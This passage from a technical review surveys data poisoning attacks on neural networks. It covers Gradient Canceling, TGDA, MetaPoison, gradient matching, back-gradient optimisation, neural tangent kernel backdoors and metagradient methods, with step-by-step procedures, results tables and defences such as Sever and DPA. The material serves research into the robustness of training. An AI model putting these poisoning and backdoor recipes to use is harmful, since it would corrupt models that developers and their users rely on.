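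*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, when the network is wide compared with its depth.

Volume is also difficult to measure in full-size networks. The usual method follows random straight lines from a minimum and measures how far each goes before the loss gets too high. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that this misses parts of the low-loss region that a straight line can't reach without crossing higher loss, and that the region may be infinite. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) finds smaller volumes around poisoned networks that generalise badly, which is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. It also suggests measuring the set of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after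 training, which would be more useful to an attacker.

This does not prevent poisoning from leading SGD to a bad minimum, because poison changes the loss surface and its basins. Huang and colleagues found their bad networks by running gradient descent on a changed loss. With two classes, rewarding a wrong answer is the same as training on the wrong label, so their procedure amounts to adding mislabelled data. But SGD will not go to a target just because it fits the clean data as well as the usual network does.

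### Seeds and batch order

Even on clean data, gradient flow from a small random start can take the two-weight network to either of two equally good endpoints. It ends near (1, 1) if a + b is positive at the start, and near (−1, −1) if a + b is negative. Both endpoints compute y = x, so an attacker who doesn't know the seed can predict the network's behaviour but has only a 50% chance of predicting its weights.

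Deep networks have far more possible endpoints. Kwok and colleagues tested whether two runs ended in the same valley by measuring the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. A rise in the middle, called a barrier, means the valleys are separate. Networks were less sensitive to small early changes if they were wider, shallower, or trained with a learning rate that rose slowly at the start, but no combination of settings removed the sensitivity. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones, so an attacker should find it easier to predict the result when the victim fine-tunes an existing model. However, more pretraining made some language models less stable.

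Knowing the seed doesn't fully solve the attacker's problem. Adding a poisoned point changes the gradient slightly from the first step, much like the small changes to the weights in these experiments. A small change to the poison may then make training end in a different valley. An attack is easier to plan when training is metasmooth, meaning that small changes to the data change the trained model gradually.

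The random seed affects a language model's predictions as well as its weights. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs became more alike until about step 256, when they mostly predicted common words regardless of context. They then grew apart until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different from one another as they had started. On rare words, the runs disagreed more at the end than at the start. The average loss fell throughout, so models can fit the data better while becoming less alike.

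These differences barely show up in the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a set of experiments on training with limited data, reports that the final loss of a 300-million-weight model had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order varied. Either source of randomness alone produced nearly the full spread, so an attacker who knew only one of them would gain little certainty about the final loss.

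Broad patterns of behaviour are more repeatable across runs than exact weights. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports that accuracy on a test with repeated names dropped temporarily during training in all nine runs of a 160-million-weight model, whether the runs differed in seed, data order or starting weights. The lowest accuracy varied widely, from 14.7% to 36.3% in the runs listed. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) finds that the influence of different kinds of text also follows similar patterns across seeds, apart from one run in which training failed. Seeds are therefore a severe obstacle to an attacker who needs exact weights, a lesser one to an attacker who needs an error of a particular size, and a smaller one still to an attacker who needs only a general kind of error.

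### A loss difference on strange inputs

An attacker can also misjudge the victim's behaviour from the loss difference. If the largest difference over all permitted inputs is small, the difference is also small on real images. But an attacker who searches for that maximum may find only strange inputs, such as pixel patterns that look like no digit. A low value then shows that the victim and the target agree on those inputs, but it is weak evidence that they agree on others.

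The two-weight linear model shows how the score can improve while the behaviour that matters stays the same. Suppose that real inputs always have x₂ = 0, and that the clean point is again x = (1, 0) with y = 1. The target is (−1, 5), which gets the sign wrong on every real input. The attacker considers two possible poisoned points:

| Candidate | Loss difference before poisoning | After adding the strange point |
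|---|---|---|
| Real input, x = (1, 0), y = −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Strange input, x = (0, 1), y = 5 | 12.5 | 0 |

The attacker picks the strange input because its loss difference is larger. Training on it moves the model from (1, 0) to (1, 5). The model's predictions on real inputs don't change, even though the largest loss difference falls from 12.5 to 2. In this example, the attacker would pick the real input next. With a deep network, the search might instead keep finding new strange inputs, or miss the real ones.

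Two models can also classify an image differently when their losses on it are close. Suppose the target gives an image of a 1 a 90% probability of being a 7, while the victim gives it 33% and still classifies it correctly. Their losses on the label "7" differ by only ln(0.90/0.33), or about 1. If the differences on strange inputs started at 50, a fall to 1 would look like convergence on a graph.

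### What could explain the failure on 1s and 7s?

The unrestricted attack by Suya and colleagues failed on a small network, even though the target came from training on flipped labels with the same starting weights and full-batch steps that the victim used. Different starting weights and random batch sampling therefore can't explain the failure, but other obstacles could.

| Obstacle | Can it block the behaviour too? | Could it explain the failure? |
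|---|---|---|
| Many weights fit the data | Yes, on inputs the data don't settle | Yes, together with strange inputs |
| Conserved quantities | Rarely, since a rescaled copy will usually do | No, the target came from the same start |
| Saddles and unstable minima | Sometimes, if no other weights give the same behaviour | Unlikely, since training had already ended at the target |
| Small basins and implicit bias | Yes | Possibly, because different poison changes the basins |
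| Seeds and batch order | Partly | No, both were fixed |
| Loss difference on strange inputs | Yes | Yes, and the repair supports it |

The most plausible explanation combines two of the causes. The attacker could invent images, and a network can often learn the labels of odd-looking images without changing how it classifies ordinary digits. The victim could therefore fit both the clean 1s and the poison. The target misclassified at least some of those 1s, so its total loss would have been higher than the victim's, and minimizing that loss would not have favored the target. Comparing the two networks' total training losses would test this.

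Mislabelled real images are much harder for the victim to fit without losing accuracy on the 1s, because they closely resemble clean images with the opposite label. This could explain why the attack worked once Suya and colleagues restricted the candidates to such images. But the restriction also replaced a difficult search over all possible images with a simple check of every candidate, which may also have helped. Searching a fixed list of both real and invented images could separate the two effects.

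The convolutional networks need a different explanation, since their accuracy was erratic even with real candidates. Every new poisoned point changed the training run from its first step, even though the seed was fixed, so the networks may have been sensitive to small changes in the data. Another possibility is that many of the victim's probabilities were close to 50%, as they may have been in the label-flipping runs.

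## Does cancelling the gradient at the target work better?

The loss at the target doesn't tell an attacker whether training will end there, because that depends on how low the loss gets elsewhere. The gradient at the target is more informative. If the training loss is strongly convex with constant m, then

‖w* − ŵ‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w*)‖ / m,

so a small gradient at the target w* guarantees that the victim's weights ŵ are close to it. The attacker can compute this gradient without training anything. In the averaging example, ten poisoned points at 6 gave the target a lower loss than the clean model, yet the victim stopped at about 0.55. With those points the average gradient at the target is about 0.91 and m is 2, so the bound allows a miss of up to 0.455. That is exactly how far short the victim falls.

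Gradient Canceling, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to bring the gradient at the target to zero. For a deep network, this doesn't guarantee that training will reach the target, since a zero gradient lets training stay there but doesn't make it go there.

### How the attack works

The attacker starts with target weights, the clean data and a budget ε, and then follows these steps:

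1. Copy a random sample of clean training examples to serve as the initial poison.
2. Compute g, the average gradient of the clean data at the target. It never changes.
3. Compute p, the average gradient of the poisoned points at the target.
4. Adjust the features of every poisoned point by a gradient step that lowers ½‖g + εp‖².
5. If the inputs have limits, move any point outside them back to the nearest permitted value.
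6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for 1,000 passes in the experiments.

The victim then trains from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. In the averaging example, ten poisoned points would start near 0 and rise together until their mean was 11.

The attack refines the KKT attack, which also balanced gradients at a target but was built for simpler models. It needs much less compute than the loss-difference attack because the attacker never retrains a model while making the poison. Each adjustment to the poison takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient calculation.

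The problem is convex if the attacker chooses a distribution over possible poisoned points. Mixing two distributions mixes their average gradients in the same proportions, so g + εp depends linearly on the distribution and its squared length is convex. Adjusting the features of a fixed number of points is harder, because a point's gradient is usually not a linear function of its features.

The one-weight logistic regression shows the difference. Suppose the clean points are at 1, the target is −1 and the poisoning ratio is 3. Poison at either −0.77 or −1.94 cancels the clean gradient, and so does an even split between the two. But putting all the poison at the midpoint, about −1.36, overshoots and leaves g + εp at about 0.10. The objective is zero at two positions and positive between them, so it isn't convex in the position. On a deep network, descent may stop at a local minimum even though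 better poison exists.

In an appendix, Lu and colleagues describe attacking the convex version with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly adds the point whose gradient most strongly opposes the remaining gradient, then adjusts the weights on the points. For a network, finding that point is itself a non-convex search. An attacker also has to upload individual examples, and so would have to convert the weighted distribution into a finite sample. Lu and colleagues chose instead to move a fixed number of equally weighted points.

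### Targets made by overwriting weights

Gradient Canceling requires harmful target weights, and label flipping had not produced them for MNIST networks. Lu and colleagues therefore used parameter corruption, a method Sun, Zhang and colleagues described in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020). It moves the trained weights along the gradient of the loss, the opposite direction from training. If the change may have a straight-line length of at most r, the method adds r × ∇L/‖∇L‖ to the weights, which raises the loss by about r‖∇L‖ when r is small.

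A random change of the same length usually does much less, because with millions of weights, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient. Sun and colleagues changed every weight of a ResNet-34 by 0.001 in the direction that raised the loss, and its accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset, fell from 72.5% to 22.2%. Random changes of that size moved accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

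The MNIST results from Lu and colleagues are not fully consistent. When they limited the change to 10% of the size of the original weights, random corruption lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 27.1 points and the gradient method lowered it by only 0.4. At 100%, the gradient method lowered it by 86.2 points and random corruption by 79.9. They don't explain the reversal, which leaves some doubt about whether their targets are the most harmful ones for a given size of change.

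A larger change makes a target more harmful but also tends to raise its reachability threshold τ, so they prepared targets with changes of several sizes and discarded those whose τ exceeded the budget. They ran Gradient Canceling on the rest and kept the targets for which the objective fell below a tenth of its initial value. From these they picked the one that lost the most accuracy on validation data.

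This test is lenient. The objective is a squared length, so a target can pass while the average gradient still has up to 32% of its initial length. The published results also describe only targets that passed, which the attack had already handled fairly well, so an arbitrary harmful target could be harder.

### Harm to five image classifiers

The main experiments covered three classifiers on MNIST, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on TinyImageNet. The attacker changed the poisoned images but not their labels. Lu and colleagues compared this attack with two others: TGDA, which anticipates the victim's training, and gradient matching, which aligns the poison's gradient with a harmful one. They trained each victim model from scratch, using one random seed for all the attacks.

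The table gives the drop in test accuracy in percentage points. The "target" column is the drop from overwriting the weights directly, and τ is the two-class threshold that the paper reports.

| Victim | Target | τ | Gradient Canceling, ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = τ | TGDA, ε = 0.03 | Gradient matching, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.87 | 1.15 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 | 2.79 | 3.33 |
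| Three-layer network, MNIST | 20.03 | 2.48 | 6.10 | 9.77 | 12.05 | 19.05 | 1.50 | 2.82 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 0.98 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 | 1.11 | 2.01 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 1.29 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 | 5.54 | 6.01 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 1.08 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 | 4.42 | 5.53 |

Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy the most in every setting. With poison equal to 3% of the clean data (ε = 0.03), it lowered each model's accuracy more than gradient matching did with as much poison as clean data (ε = 1). Its lead over TGDA was wider at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.03 on the three MNIST models but narrower on the two ResNets. On the ResNet-18 at ε = 1, Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by 18.3 points and TGDA by 17.2.

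This is far better than the loss-based attacks achieved on networks, and the models here were larger and trained in the ordinary way. The differences at ε = 0.03 are so large that seed-to-seed variation is unlikely to explain them. Smaller differences, such as the 1.1 points just mentioned, are harder to judge because the results don't include the spread across seeds.

In a side experiment on MNIST, the attacker replaced a random 3% of the clean images instead of adding to them. This raised the damage by at most 0.25 points.

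### Did the victims reach their targets?

Lu and colleagues show retraining producing the chosen model in only one case, linear regression. On a small synthetic dataset, the victim learned the target line at every poisoning budget, and the poison lay farther from the clean data when the budget was smaller. Gradient matching produced a different line for each budget. However, squared loss is convex in linear regression, so this test avoids the main difficulty with networks.

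The results for the networks include accuracy drops and the size of the remaining gradient, but not the distance between the trained weights and the target, or how often the trained and target models make the same predictions. At ε = τ, the trained ResNet-18 loses 20.0 points of accuracy and its target loses 21.7, but the two models may still make different mistakes.

The attacks did much of their harm at poison ratios too low to make the target stationary. For the ResNet-18 target, the proved ten-class minimum ratio is 0.33, but at 0.03 the victim lost 13.7 points, compared with 21.7 at the target itself. For the logistic regression target, the minimum is 0.29. At 0.1, about a third of that, the victim lost 63.8 points, or 90% of the target's damage. These victims can't have settled exactly at their targets, but the attacks still did most of what an attacker would want.

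In another test, a victim lost more accuracy than its target. Lu and colleagues halved the weights of the logistic regression target, which leaves its predictions unchanged and lowers the reported threshold τ from 1.15 to 0.54. At ε = 0.03, the victim's loss of accuracy rose from 23.0 to 44.1 points. At ε = 1, it reached 79.6 points, compared with 70.9 for the target. A victim with the target's weights would have lost exactly 70.9 points, so its weights must have been different, even though ε exceeded τ and the loss was convex. Either the attack hadn't fully cancelled the gradient or the victim's training stopped too soon.

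The reported threshold also has a problem, because the two-class formula isn't a proved limit for multiclass models. In one experiment, Lu and colleagues' targets were models that TGDA had produced with a poison ratio of ε = 1. They reported τ = 2.33 for the logistic regression model. But a ratio of 1 had already produced that model, so 2.33 can't be the minimum if training had converged. The proved formula gives about 0.59, which is consistent with a ratio of 1 being enough.

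Gradient Canceling also did worse than it could have on this target. At ε = 1 it lowered the victim's accuracy by 5.5 points, while the TGDA poison that had created the target, which was the same size, lowered it by 9.0. The two-class threshold may therefore predict where Gradient Canceling does poorly rather than where poisoning becomes impossible.

That affects how to read a further set of experiments, in which Lu and colleagues fixed the budget at ε = 1 and varied the targets. When τ was above 1, the remaining gradient levelled off above zero, and it was larger for higher τ. In their replies to reviewers (*ICML 2023 rebuttal*), they acknowledged that the attack may not be perfectly optimised and softened their conclusion to say that a larger ratio "may be necessary".

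The replies also concede that a budget below τ may achieve a similar drop in accuracy and that zero gradient is only a necessary condition for non-convex models. "Model-Targeted" was added to the title after a reviewer objected that the original claimed too much. The replies still go too far in stating that a budget below τ can't bring the victim close to the target. In the one-weight example, the target −1 needs a ratio of 2.63, but a ratio of 2.5 produces a weight of about −0.96.

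Training can miss the target even when the poison cancels the gradient there perfectly. At the saddle (0, 0) of the two-weight network, for example, Gradient Canceling would return its initial copies of clean examples unchanged, and training would go elsewhere. Lu and colleagues mention that one could add a condition on curvature or stability, but their attack has none. One could train two victims on the same poison, one starting at the target and the other at random weights, to tell whether an attack failed because of poor cancellation or because of the path training took. If the first stayed at the target and the second went elsewhere, the path would be the cause.

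### Ordinary pixel values and two defences

The MNIST results in the main table come from poison whose pixel values could fall outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the range of the clean images, the attack lost about 40% to 60% of its effect. Clipped poison still did more damage than TGDA or gradient matching in every MNIST setting. There are no clipped results for CIFAR-10 or TinyImageNet, so it is unclear how much of the 13.7-point drop on the ResNet-18 would remain if the attacker had to submit valid images.

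They also tested a defence called Sever, which removes the training points whose gradients are most extreme along the direction in which the gradients vary most. The table gives the accuracy drops at ε = 0.03.

| Victim on MNIST | Unclipped | Clipped | Unclipped, after Sever | Clipped, after Sever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 | 11.28 | 12.81 | 9.66 |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 | 3.25 | 3.22 | 2.26 |
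| Convolutional network | 9.55 | 5.87 | 5.55 | 4.36 |

(The paper gives the first figure as 22.97 in its main results and 22.79 here.)

Sever removed a little under half of the unclipped attack's damage and a smaller share of the clipped attack's. Lu and colleagues conclude that clipping makes the attack more robust, but the unclipped attack still did more damage after Sever in every setting they tried, so an attacker facing this defence would gain nothing by clipping. Sever helped less as the budget grew, and at ε = 1 it recovered only 2.0 of the 67.0 points that logistic regression had lost.

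Gradient Canceling at ε = 0.03 did more harm to each model after the Sever defence than TGDA did with no defence. Sever also reduced TGDA's damage, for instance from 1.50 to 1.32 points on the three-layer network, according to Lu's 2025 thesis. Two other defences barely affected Gradient Canceling at that budget. Removing the data points with the most influence on the model recovered less than one point, and MaxUp, which trains on randomly altered copies of the data, recovered at most 0.2 points.

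Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) changes the training procedure. The victim splits the data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned point can influence only one classifier, so a large enough majority guarantees that a given number of poisoned points can't change the answer. Lu and colleagues used ε = 0.008, a budget at which this guarantee covered about half the test images.

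With 3,000 parts, DPA cut the attack's damage from 8.25 to 4.21 points for logistic regression and from 2.77 to 1.52 for the convolutional network. But it also lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on clean data from 99.13% to 93.15%, which is below the roughly 96.4% that the undefended network scored after the attack. The three-layer network was also more accurate under attack without DPA than with it. DPA was worthwhile here only for logistic regression, though its guarantee also covers stronger attacks than this one.

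A victim who discovers the poison after training can retrain without it. "Unlearning" methods take less compute and try to remove the influence of chosen examples from a finished model, but Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that these methods don't undo the effects of poisoning.

### When only the last layer can change

Many developers freeze a network that someone else has pre-trained and train only a linear classifier on its features. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts Gradient Canceling to this setting. The loss is convex in the weights of the last layer, so cancelling the gradient at the target also makes the target a minimum. The starting weights and the path of training matter much less, and the attacker's main problem is finding suitable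 images.

The first experiments used a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10 images without labels. The last layer then learned to classify the same images and reached 89.7% accuracy. Corrupting that layer directly lowered its accuracy by about 36.6 points. The table shows how close different kinds of poison came to that drop at ε = 0.03.

| What the attacker could submit | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| Features, bypassing the frozen network | 36.61 |
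| Images with any pixel values | 29.54 |
| Images in the normal range and close to real ones | 2.50 |
| Images matched to the poisoned features, strict similarity | 6.30 |
| Images matched to the poisoned features, loose similarity | 14.37 |

When Lu and colleagues allowed any pixel values, a larger budget of ε = 0.5 brought the victim to 53.15% accuracy, the same as the target to two decimal places. Because the loss is convex, the victim likely at least came close to the target weights, although they again measured only accuracy. At ε = 0.03, the poisoned images looked like noise and had values about 100 times larger than clean ones. When they limited the values and penalised differences from real images, the attack lost more than 90% of its effect.

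They then split the attack into two steps, first using Gradient Canceling to choose harmful features and then searching for images that produce those features while still resembling real photographs. This improved on the direct attack, but only the looser version did substantial damage. Its images had visible noise and values about 5.5 times the normal range.

The results were similar for a ResNet-50 that had been pre-trained on ImageNet and given a new last layer for CIFAR-10. At ε = 0.03, unrestricted poison lowered its accuracy by 39.4 points and restricted poison by 4.4. Feature matching caused a 21.5-point drop, but about 12% of its images had abnormally large values, and removing those images reduced the drop to 7.2 points. For a vision transformer, the drops were 40.1 points without restrictions and 4.3 with them.

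Lu and colleagues conclude that no existing attack exactly reproduces the target with a limited number of normal-looking images. Training here only had to minimize a convex loss, so the difficulty came from the images. The attacker knew which features would move the last layer's weights almost exactly to the target but couldn't find normal-looking images that produced them.

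## Can the attacker plan for the whole training run?

With Gradient Canceling, the attacker sets up the target weights as a point where training should stop, but does not control the path training takes. In another family of attacks, the attacker estimates how changing one training image would change the final trained network, then adjusts the image. The attacks in this family that researchers have tried on deep networks aim for an effect, such as low test accuracy, rather than a particular set of weights.

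### The two-level problem

For a general score φ of the trained network, the objective-driven attacker's nested problem becomes:

choose the poison P to minimise φ(ŵ(P)),
where ŵ(P) minimises the training loss on the clean data and P together.

Lower scores are better for the attacker. To cause general damage, the attacker sets φ to the negative of the held-out loss, and to get one image misclassified, to the loss on that image with the wrong label. A deep network has many minimisers, so the second line doesn't determine a unique ŵ. A more faithful version replaces that line with ŵ(P) = M(D ∪ P), the weights that the victim's training run returns on the clean data D plus the poison P.

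To improve a poisoned image x in small steps, the attacker needs the gradient of φ with respect to x. By the chain rule,

dφ/dx = (dŵ/dx)ᵀ ∇φ(ŵ).

The factor ∇φ(ŵ) takes one ordinary gradient calculation. The response of the trained weights to the image, dŵ/dx, is harder to compute, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate it.

For a strongly convex loss there is an exact formula. The training gradient is zero at ŵ both before and after a small change to x, and differentiating that condition gives

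dŵ/dx = −H⁻¹ × (derivative of the training gradient with respect to x),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In the averaging example, with 100 clean points and ten poisoned ones, H is 220 and the other factor is −2, so moving one poisoned point by 1 moves the estimate by 2/220 = 1/110.

This formula, known as implicit differentiation, doesn't include the starting weights, batches or learning rate. It also requires H to have an inverse, which H lacks when many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) add in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* that inverting H takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, and that the formula is accurate only if the attacker has trained the model almost perfectly.

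### Running training backwards

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the minimiser with the result of T steps of gradient descent. Each step is a simple calculation on the data and the current weights, so the attacker can apply the chain rule to all T steps, from last to first. The method assumes that the victim trains by smooth updates and that T steps are enough to show which way the poison moves the weights.

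This assumption is safe for the averaging victim. With a learning rate of 0.1 on the average loss, one step changes the estimate w to 0.8w + 0.2z̄, where z̄ is the mean of the data. The final step passes on 0.2 of any change in z̄, the step before it 0.16, and so on. The last ten steps account for 89% of the full effect, and the last 60 for practically all of it.

Going backwards requires the weights at every step, and storing them takes a lot of memory for a large network. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this by retracing the run with w(t−1) = w(t) + α∇L(w(t)). This reversal is only approximate, although they describe it as exact. The original step used the gradient at w(t−1), while the backward step uses the gradient at w(t). If z̄ is 0, a forward step takes the averaging victim from 1 to 0.8, and the backward step returns it to 0.96. After 60 steps in each direction, it is at 0.086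 instead of 1. The error does no harm here because the second derivative is the same everywhere, but in a network the attacker would compute second derivatives at the wrong weights.

They tested the attack on small problems. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, making about 15% of the data poison raised the error to as much as 30% for two linear classifiers and to 25% for a network with ten hidden neurons. They also attacked logistic regression on 1,000 MNIST digits, trying to make it read 8s as 3s. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%. Lu and colleagues found that the attack had far less effect on networks trained on all of MNIST.

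### Looking two steps ahead

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) simulates only two SGD steps at a time. The attacker wants the model to give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label, and may alter training images only slightly, without changing their labels. The attacker starts from some weights w₀, takes two training steps on the mixed data to reach w₂, computes φ(w₂), and changes the poison to lower it.

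Poison made with a single network overfitted to the weights of that network at that epoch (one pass through the data) and failed to steer networks with new random starts. The attacker therefore uses 24 networks, each one epoch further into training than the last:

1. Simulate two steps on the mixed data from each network's current weights.
2. Average the 24 values of φ and adjust the poison to lower the average.
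3. Train each network for one more epoch on clean data.
4. Replace any network that has finished training with a newly initialised one.
5. Repeat 60 times.

The attacker assumes that if the poison helps two steps later at every stage of training, these effects will add up to the desired result at the end. Because the 24 networks follow clean training, the attacker also assumes that poisoned training passes through similar weights.

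Huang and colleagues defend the short horizon by citing a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from looking only K steps back shrinks exponentially with K. The averaging victim behaves this way, since the influence of older data fades by a factor of 0.8 per step. But the influence of older data can also grow. For example, the one-weight loss (w² − 1)² has two valleys, and the poison can add a term −δw, which pushes the weight to the right with strength δ. Close to the hump at 0, a learning rate of 0.05 multiplies any earlier nudge by about 1.2 per step, so a run that starts at −0.001 amplifies a nudge more than 200-fold in 30 steps. Early data can then determine which valley the weight ends up in, and a two-step simulation late in the run would miss this.

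The attack nevertheless worked on victims trained from scratch with unknown seeds. Huang and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 by altering pictures of dogs, so that the victim would classify a chosen bird as a dog. They tried ten target birds and trained six victims for each. The attack succeeded 72% of the time on a ResNet20, and between 40% and 90% of the time across the networks and pairs of classes they tested. Overall accuracy barely changed. Poison made on one architecture also worked on others to varying degrees.

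### Matching one gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, pursue the same goal without simulating any training steps. They take one network trained on clean data, hold its weights fixed, and compute the gradient that would teach it the wrong label for the chosen image. They then alter the poisoned images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction, which means minimising

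1 − cos(gradient for the wrong label, total gradient of the poisoned images).

A training step of −α∇L, where L is the training loss, changes the attacker's loss φ by about −α∇L·∇φ. If the angle between the two gradients is below 90 degrees, a small enough step lowers both losses. Geiping and colleagues prove that if this alignment persists and the steps are small enough, φ falls at every step and its gradient tends to zero.

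Alignment along the whole path is a strong assumption, since the attacker arranges it at only one set of weights. The proof also concerns the gradient of the entire training set, but the attacker controls only the direction of the poisoned part's gradient. Near the end of training the clean gradient is small, so the poisoned gradient can dominate, but early in training the clean gradient is large and can outweigh it. When Geiping and colleagues measured alignment during training, the average stayed positive throughout on poisoned data. On clean data it was positive at first and then turned negative.

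Gradient matching starts from weights that the victim's model is likely to pass near during training and pushes the model from there, whereas Gradient Canceling works at the harmful target weights.

On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, gradient matching fooled a ResNet-18 in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. The gradient-matching researchers estimate that MetaPoison takes about as much computation as 9,000 epochs of ordinary training, while their method takes about one, not counting preparation of the clean network. They could therefore poison ImageNet in under four GPU-hours. Changing 0.05% of its images fooled a newly trained ResNet-18 about 80% of the time.

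The attack is sensitive to some details of training. Poison made without random crops and flips succeeded every time against victims who also trained without them, but only 32.5% of the time against victims who used them. Including the crops and flips when making the poison raised the success rate against those victims to 91%. On a separate benchmark with smaller changes to the images, poison made on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials against that architecture, but in only 8% against a VGG11.

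### Letting the victim respond

The TGDA attack by Lu and colleagues applies implicit differentiation to networks. It alternates between improving the poison and training a simulated victim on it. The attacker estimates the victim's response with −H⁻¹, as in the convex formula, but without building or inverting H. A separate network generates all the poisoned images at once, so a larger budget doesn't make the attack take longer.

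Lu and colleagues describe this as the limit of looking infinitely many steps ahead. However, the simulated run continues from the current weights into the nearest valley, while the real victim restarts from random weights. In the one-weight example, training from −0.001 without poison ends at −1. Implicit differentiation at −1 predicts that a push of δ = 0.1 would move the endpoint to about −0.99, but a new run from −0.001 with that push crosses the hump and ends near 1.01.

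Modelling the victim's response still makes a large difference. When Lu and colleagues never updated the simulated victim, the poison lowered the accuracy of a three-layer MNIST network by 0.02 points. With 20 victim updates for each poison update, accuracy fell by 1.50 points. They also adapted MetaPoison to reduce overall accuracy. At ε = 0.03, it lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2.05 points, compared with 5.54 for TGDA. TGDA took 162 hours on eight GPUs to attack that network.

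### Replacing the network with a kernel

Another way to predict the end of training is to replace the network with a model whose training has an exact solution. Near some weights w₀, a network's output is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

This approximation is linear in w, so with squared loss the training problem is convex again. The solution depends on the inputs only through the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀), which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. An attacker can therefore compute the trained model's predictions directly and differentiate them with respect to the poison. This assumes that K stays the same throughout training, which is true in the limit of infinitely wide networks but only roughly true of real ones.

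Hayase and Oh (2022) used this method in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* to plant backdoors in a network that distinguishes trucks from deer. The trigger was a faint striped pattern, and an attack succeeded when the model gave triggered images the attacker's label. The table compares poison designed with the kernel against poison made the usual way, by adding the trigger to random images and changing their labels.

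| Poisoned images | Designed poison, on the kernel | Designed poison, on the network | Usual recipe, on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Without any poison, the network gave the attacker's label to 5.5% of triggered images, so a single designed image, which nearly always worked on the simplified model, rarely worked on the real one. With 30 designed images, the gap between the two models was small. The usual recipe needed about 300 images to do as well as those 30.

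The choice of w₀ also mattered. With ten images, an attack using a kernel from a network already trained on clean data had a 72.1% success rate on the real network, compared with 11.3% for a kernel from random starting weights and 23.1% for one for an infinitely wide network. Hayase and Oh found that all the attacks worked well on their own kernels, so the failures came from kernels that modeled the real network's training poorly.

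Neural tangent generalisation attacks use a similar kernel to make a whole dataset useless for training. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) compares them with seven newer or competing methods. A ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by the neural tangent attack reached 55.3% test accuracy, and five of the seven other methods reduced accuracy further. Adversarial training, in which the victim trains on deliberately perturbed images, restored a VGG19's accuracy to 83.4%, close to the roughly 85% it reaches on clean data.

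Forecasting training accurately may contribute little to the success of these attacks. Hapuarachchi and Xiong fitted a logistic regression to the altered training images and got 99.8% of their labels right, compared with 48.0% on clean images. The alterations evidently mark each class with a simple pattern, which a network can learn instead of the objects in the pictures. The attacker also alters the entire training set, so there are no clean data to counteract the alterations.

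### Differentiating the full run

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) computes the gradient through every step of training instead of approximating it. It treats the training run as a function A that turns adjustable inputs z, such as the pixels of the poisoned images, into final weights. For a function φ of those weights, the metagradient is the gradient of φ(A(z)) with respect to z.

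The calculation uses the chain rule, as the back-gradient attack does. Let s(t) be the state of training after t steps, meaning the weights and anything else the optimiser keeps. The attacker works out how φ depends on s(T), then on s(T−1), and so on back to the start, adding the direct effect of z on the update at each step.

REPLAY, the algorithm by Engstrom and colleagues, saves a few training states and reruns parts of training to recover the others, because even plain SGD isn't reversible. It splits the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and then splits each segment again in the same way. For T steps, it stores about k × log_k(T) states and takes about 1 + log_k(T) training runs, plus the backward calculations. For 1,024 steps, k = 2 requires about 20 saved states and 11 runs, while k = 32 requires about 64 states and three runs. Rerunning a segment must give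 the same weights each time, so the batch order and all other randomness have to stay fixed during the calculation.

Even when computed exactly, the metagradients on standard training setups were often infinite and generally didn't help to improve z. Engstrom and colleagues traced this to the shape of φ(A(z)), which can change abruptly when the data change slightly.

### What metasmoothness measures

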